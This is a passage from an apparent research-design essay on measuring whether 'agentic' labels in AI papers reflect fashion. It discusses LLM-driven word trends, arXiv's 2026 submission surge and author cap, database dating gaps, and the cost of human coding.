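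Researchers could improve the test by comparing each author's papers that use the label with those that don't. They could also search earlier versions on arXiv for papers whose titles gained "agentic" in revision while the methods stayed almost the same, and compare their later citations with those of similar papers whose revised titles did not add the word. There may be too few such papers for firm conclusions.

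Random assignment properly solves the problem. The test with original and altered abstracts uses it, and a funder could do the same by sending reviewers two versions of the same proposal. If a regression finds an effect and the corresponding experiment does not, the experiment is better evidence of whether readers respond to the word.

### When language models choose the words

Since 2023, many authors have used language models to write or edit their papers, which by itself changes how often certain words appear. In *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, Thelwall and Kousha (2026) tracked 80 terms across 1.25 million articles from one publisher. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of articles containing "underscores" rose from 0.8% to 22.8%, and the share containing "leveraging" from 1.2% to 15.7%.

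If models also overuse "agentic" or "autonomous", the labeled share could rise without any author deciding to follow a fashion. The topic search could be skewed too, because a phrase such as "leveraging external tools" would match more papers in 2025 than in 2021 even if the same number of researchers worked with tools. The search should therefore avoid words that models are known to overuse.

The study could also score each paper for AI-like style and include the score in X. A score based on several words works better than one based on a single word, because these words now tend to occur together. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2025) reports that the correlation between "underscore" and "pivotal" in biomedical papers rose from 0.03 in 2022 to 0.45 in 2024. The word list needs updating every year, since 30 of the 80 terms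 became less common in 2025. "Delve" fell from 4.9% of articles to 2.1%, perhaps because newer models use it less or because authors learned to delete it.

Such a score cannot distinguish text that a model wrote from text that a model edited, or from the work of people who have picked up the style. Adjusting for it could also hide a real effect: if language models help spread the label, the adjustment removes part of what the study is meant to measure. The researchers should report β with and without the score.

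Researchers should also record where in a paper the label appears. Thelwall and Kousha found that a word's use in abstracts is a poor guide to its use in full texts. Putting "agentic" in a title also makes a different claim from mentioning it once in the introduction.

### arXiv's surge and the October cap

arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, as Boboris wrote in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). On 1 October 2026 it limited each submitter to two new papers a month, as a stopgap while it decides how to handle papers written with advanced AI tools.

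Contaldi found that, from December 2025, papers outside computer science were 17% above their previous trend and mathematics papers were 27% above theirs, while the main AI category did not exceed its own fast-rising trend. Total submissions were about 12% above trend. Dividing agent papers by all arXiv papers would therefore make their share look about 11% too low in 2026 because mathematicians were posting more. The labeled share avoids this problem because it divides by papers on the same topic.

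The cap has not reduced total submissions, which reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But it may change which papers appear. A researcher with six finished papers can post only two this month, and may pick those with the most fashionable titles. The labeled share would then rise even though researchers had not changed how they word their papers.

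The main study should therefore stop at September 2026. The months after the cap could serve as a separate test. If the labeled share jumps in October among authors who used to post three or more papers a month, but not among the rest, prolific authors are probably choosing papers by their labels. The test would be rough because, as Contaldi notes, public data do not identify who submitted a paper, and a co-author can submit in a colleague's place.

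arXiv's computer science section also now expects surveys and position papers to have passed peer review first, though The Decoder reports that ordinary research papers are unaffected. Surveys probably use broad labels more than experimental papers do, so the study should exclude surveys from every year. Submission rules could skew conference counts too, because newcomers may use different vocabulary from established researchers. For its 2027 meeting, ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, allows 20 submissions per author but only one from anyone who has never published at a major AI conference.

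### Gaps and dates in the databases

Databases can give different dates for the same paper. Kousha and Thelwall found that AI-associated words rose in OpenAlex in 2023 but not in 2024, while other databases showed much larger increases in 2024. They suggest that OpenAlex often uses the date of the first preprint, which can put it about a year ahead of the other databases. Because "agentic" spread so fast, a year's error could make the boom appear to start before the technology that might explain it. The study should date every paper by its first public version and repeat the main counts in a second database.

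Even counts from a single website can differ. Avasthi (2026) writes that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years. Contaldi's growth rates, which include papers cross-listed from other fields, imply that the category roughly doubled. The researchers would have to choose one rule for counting cross-listed papers and keep to it.

### Cost and order of work

The counting would take little time. Contaldi directed an AI agent that collected the arXiv data, analysed them and drafted the paper in less than four hours, and estimates that a conventional version would have taken at least a working week. The human reading would take far longer. If, for each of 500 papers, two people spend five minutes on the abstract and two others spend 25 minutes on the methods section, the first test takes 500 hours.

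The split between topic and label is therefore a sensible first test, because it needs only a rough sorting by autonomy. If the labeled share has barely risen among systems of similar autonomy, the first of the three conditions fails for research papers, and the other tests are unnecessary. If it has risen sharply, the experiment with altered abstracts should come next, because it needs no funder's permission and tests whether readers respond to the word.
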